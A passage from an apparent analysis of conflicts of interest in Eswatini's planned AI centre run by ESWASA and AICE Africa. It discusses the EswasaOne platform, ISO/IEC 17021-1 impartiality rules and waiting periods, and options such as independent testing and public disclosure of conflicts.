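The first AI system the partners could check is ESWASA's own, EswasaOne. allAfrica reported that it is to combine information about standards, workflows for certification and inspection, and ESWASA's internal management. It is expected to have a conversational interface and to automate some of the work. For example, a chilli sauce maker might ask it which labelling standard applies, and an inspector might use it to file a report from a factory.

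The chatbot could help small firms that know little about standards. But if it gives a water bottler the wrong limit for bacteria, the bottler may waste money or sell unsafe water. A certifier's files also contain its clients' faults and sometimes their methods, which would be useful to a competitor. If the software marks some applications as low risk, a busy reviewer may stop reading them carefully. The partners haven't announced how much of a certification decision, if any, they intend to automate.

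ESWASA's accreditation comes up for renewal in 2027. If EswasaOne handles the records of ESWASA's ISO 9001 clients, SADCAS will presumably ask then how the platform works.

### Where the conflicts could arise

Nobody has reported any wrongdoing by ESWASA or AICE Africa. The risks come from the centre's design and would exist even if everyone involved were scrupulous.

The centre is meant to help businesses and public institutions adopt AI, and it may later certify them. Suppose it helps a lender in Manzini choose a credit model and write an AI policy, and a year later the lender applies for a certificate. The auditor would have to judge her own colleagues' advice. If she said it was poor, she would embarrass them and might put off other customers.

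AICE Africa has a different problem because it is responsible for technical implementation, which presumably includes EswasaOne, and will also help decide how the centre assesses AI. A developer who has never worried about one client's files leaking to another may not think to include a test for it. Weak points in AICE Africa's own products could then unintentionally become gaps in the centre's methods. Kamara's roles at Equity Group and AfyaRekod add to the problem.

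ESWASA's legal protection from claims over certified products also removes one reason to be careful, so concern for its reputation and accreditation would have to provide more of the incentive.

### The rules in ISO/IEC 17021-1

ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems, addresses the first of these conflicts. Clause 5.2.5 bars a certifier from providing consultancy on management systems, or even offering it, as European Accreditation notes in *Question 41.1 Impartiality*. The ban also covers every part of the same legal entity and anything under the certifier's organisational control. If the certifier is part of a government, the ban applies to that part of the government.

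Consultancy means taking part in setting up, running or maintaining a management system, including writing a client's manuals or giving specific advice on how to develop the system. ACCREDIA (2019), the Italian accreditor, identifies two risks behind the ban: self-interest, because the certifier earns money from the advice, and self-assessment, because it would be checking its own work. IAS (2021), an American accreditor, notes that a certifier can still exchange information with its clients. An auditor may therefore explain what a clause requires but may not write the lender's policy.

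Two other clauses involve waiting periods. If a certifier has done a client's internal audits, the recognised safeguard is to wait at least two years before certifying that client. European Accreditation's *Question 33.1 Impartiality* applies the same wait when a separate body that has a relationship with the certifier advised the client. AICE Africa would surely count as such a body, so if it finished helping a lender with its AI management system in June 2028, ESWASA should not certify the lender before June 2030.

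| Service to a lender | Likely position if ESWASA is the certifier |
|---|---|
| General course on ISO/IEC 42001 | Acceptable, if it includes no advice specific to the lender |
| ESWASA writes the lender's AI policy | Forbidden |
| ESWASA does the lender's internal audit | Two-year wait |
| AICE Africa sets up the lender's AI management system | Two-year wait |
| AICE Africa only installs a chatbot | Unclear |

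Whether the centre can sell advice on AI management systems therefore depends on its legal form, which is still unknown. If it is a department of ESWASA or a company that ESWASA controls, it can't sell this advice to anyone, including firms that will never want a certificate. If AICE Africa provides the advice as a separate organisation, the waiting period applies instead.

It is unclear whether the ban covers installing a chatbot, because the ban is on consultancy about management systems, and a chatbot is not a management system. AICE Africa could install one without touching the lender's policies or risk records. But ESWASA's auditor would then have to check whether the lender had properly controlled its supplier, and that supplier would be ESWASA's partner. The partners would be wise to apply the two-year wait here too, even if the clause doesn't require it.

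Individual auditors may also lack independence, especially in a small country. Certifiers elsewhere hire contract auditors who also work as consultants or are employed as quality managers at certified companies. European Accreditation's *Question 37.13 ISO 17021-1:2015, clause 9.1.3* concerns the second case. Eswatini will have few people who understand both AI and auditing, and the banks that need audits will probably employ several of them.

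### How the partners could reply

The partners could separate the staff who advise from those who audit. This is sensible, but it doesn't solve the main problem, because clause 5.2.5 applies to the whole legal entity. It would also be difficult with a team of three.

They could have an experienced auditor from Botswana and a university statistician, neither of whom had worked for AICE Africa, read each audit file and decide whether to grant the certificate. That would make it harder for a partner to save a favoured client from failing. But these outsiders would see only what the original auditor had written down, as the regulator in Gujarat did, so they would need the power to order a recheck.

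Publishing conflicts of interest would cost almost nothing. ESWASA could keep a public list of the organisations that AICE Africa has advised, supplied or invested in, with dates, and include Kamara's other posts. A foreign bank could then judge a certificate for itself. Relying on disclosure alone would be a mistake, because auditors' reports in Gujarat were false even though everyone knew who paid the auditors.

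An independent assessment of EswasaOne may be the most useful step. ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids one certifier from certifying another's quality management system, and an accreditor might also be uneasy about one certifying ESWASA's AI management. Testing the platform itself would be simpler. A university team could ask the chatbot several hundred questions about standards in English and siSwati, try to get it to reveal another client's files, and check how often staff overrule its suggestions. The team should choose the questions without help from AICE Africa, and ESWASA should agree in advance to publish the results, including failures.

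The partners could also give up one of the two services. Plenty of companies can help a lender adopt AI, but Eswatini has only one accredited certifier. If ESWASA kept to general training, testing and certification, and AICE Africa agreed not to sell to organisations that wanted ESWASA certification, most of these conflicts would disappear. AICE Africa would lose some business, and the partners would have to find another way to pay for its work.
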